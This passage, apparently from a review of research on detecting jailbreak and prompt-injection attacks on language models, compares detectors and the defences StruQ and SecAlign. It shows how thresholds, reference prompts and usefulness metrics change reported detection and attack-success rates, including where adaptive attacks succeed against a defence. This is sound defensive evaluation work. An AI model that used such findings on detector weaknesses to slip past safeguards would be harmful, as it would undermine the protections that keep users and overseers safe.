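| MTK, Llama 2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama 3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
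| Linear probe, Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| GradSafe, Llama 2 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |

On Llama 2, MTK's true positive rate (TPR) fell by 39.5 points although neither the detector nor the attacks had changed. If a researcher used the first test's 96.5% as the baseline and then ran an adaptive attack with the second threshold, the attack would appear to have lowered the TPR by 39.5 points even if it had no effect. The baseline here depends on which harmless prompts set the threshold, whereas for RedHerring it depended on how many attacked texts the test set contained.

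Even a 5% limit on false positives is lenient for a filter that blocks prompts outright. At that rate, the filter would block 50,000 of every million harmless prompts, compared with 500 at the production rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. A first-stage detector can raise more false alarms because a second filter checks them. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' production system flags about 5.5% of traffic, which takes extra compute but doesn't itself block any prompts.

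Tehabsim and colleagues therefore also used a stricter budget of 1%, again with thresholds set on real users' prompts. On Llama 3, the results were:

| Detector | Average AUROC | TPR at 5% budget | TPR at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

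At the 1% budget, the linear probe's 41.6% was the best average of any internal detector on any model. MTK has the highest AUROC and the best detection at 5%, but at 1% it catches less than half as many attacks as the probe and barely more than perplexity. Perplexity's average AUROC is not far above chance because it does well on only a few families with very strange text, but it still detects attacks in those families at a strict threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to this model, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the methods themselves.

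Results differ widely between families, which the averages don't show. For the SAA family, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama 3 but a TPR of 0.2% at the 5% budget. Nearly all the SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts, but not high enough to pass the threshold. On Llama 2, raising the actual FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased MTK's detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%. Because this result depends so heavily on the threshold, it is a poor baseline for measuring an attack.

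### How the reference prompts change the result

MTK's 1,600 reference prompts are half harmless and half malicious. To test how much the choice of reference prompts matters, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling the SAA family, none of which were in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to meet the 5% budget each time and averaged the results over three sets of reference prompts.

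| Model | SAA detected, original → control | SAA detected, SAA-like references | Other families, original → SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

On Llama 3, the change raised MTK's detection of SAA prompts from almost none to all of them. Detection of the other eleven attack families fell, so the average over all twelve rose only from about 72% to 75%. On Mistral, both SAA detection and the average fell. Adding examples of a known attack therefore doesn't always improve a detector of this kind.

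MTK's results also depended on the random choice of reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new sets of reference prompts, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. It was 100% with the settings MTK's developers had released, but the median over 50 random versions was 30.3%. If an adaptive attack reduced detection to 10%, the drop would be 90 points from the released version but about 20 from the median. By average AUROC, the released settings ranked first out of 50 on three of the four models and second on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but they recommend testing several sets of reference prompts.

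### Keeping the model useful

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that researchers should measure both how well a defence stops varied attacks, including adaptive ones, and how useful the model remains. They want detectors to be judged by their false positive rate and the share of attacks they miss, because AUROC doesn't show whether the chosen threshold works.

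Jia and colleagues tested two detectors against the same non-adaptive attack. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 but missed 69% of the attacks. Some threshold must have separated attacked from clean texts almost perfectly, but the detector used a different one. On a set of seven language tasks, PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught every attack, but it also flagged 89% of clean texts, so it did only 11 points better than flagging texts at random. They also found that results against non-adaptive attacks often fail to predict results against adaptive ones, as researchers had found with image detectors.

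The clearest result they reversed concerns the usefulness of models defended by StruQ and SecAlign, which retrain a model to ignore planted instructions. The developers of these defences had measured usefulness by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The defended and undefended models beat the reference, an older OpenAI model, about equally often, so the developers concluded that the defences did no harm.

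Jia and colleagues used the undefended model itself as the reference. Two equally good models would each win about half the time, but StruQ won 21.6% and SecAlign 36.4%. Scores on tasks with known answers also fell:

| Model | Win rate against the undefended model | Score on seven language tasks | Accuracy on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
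| SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

SecAlign has the better win rate but the lower score on the seven tasks, so neither measure can replace the other. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. The undefended model scored 20 points above guessing, and SecAlign lost 11 of those points.

The protection also shrank when the tests became more varied. StruQ's developers reported that a strong automated attack succeeded 4% of the time, mostly in tests where the planted instruction was to print one fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues used many different planted tasks and measured 80% for the same type of attack, compared with 100% on the undefended model. They tested only 50 examples, but sampling error can't explain the difference between 4% and 80%. *PIArena* (2026), a later platform for testing defences against prompt injection, also reports both attack success and performance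 on the user's task.
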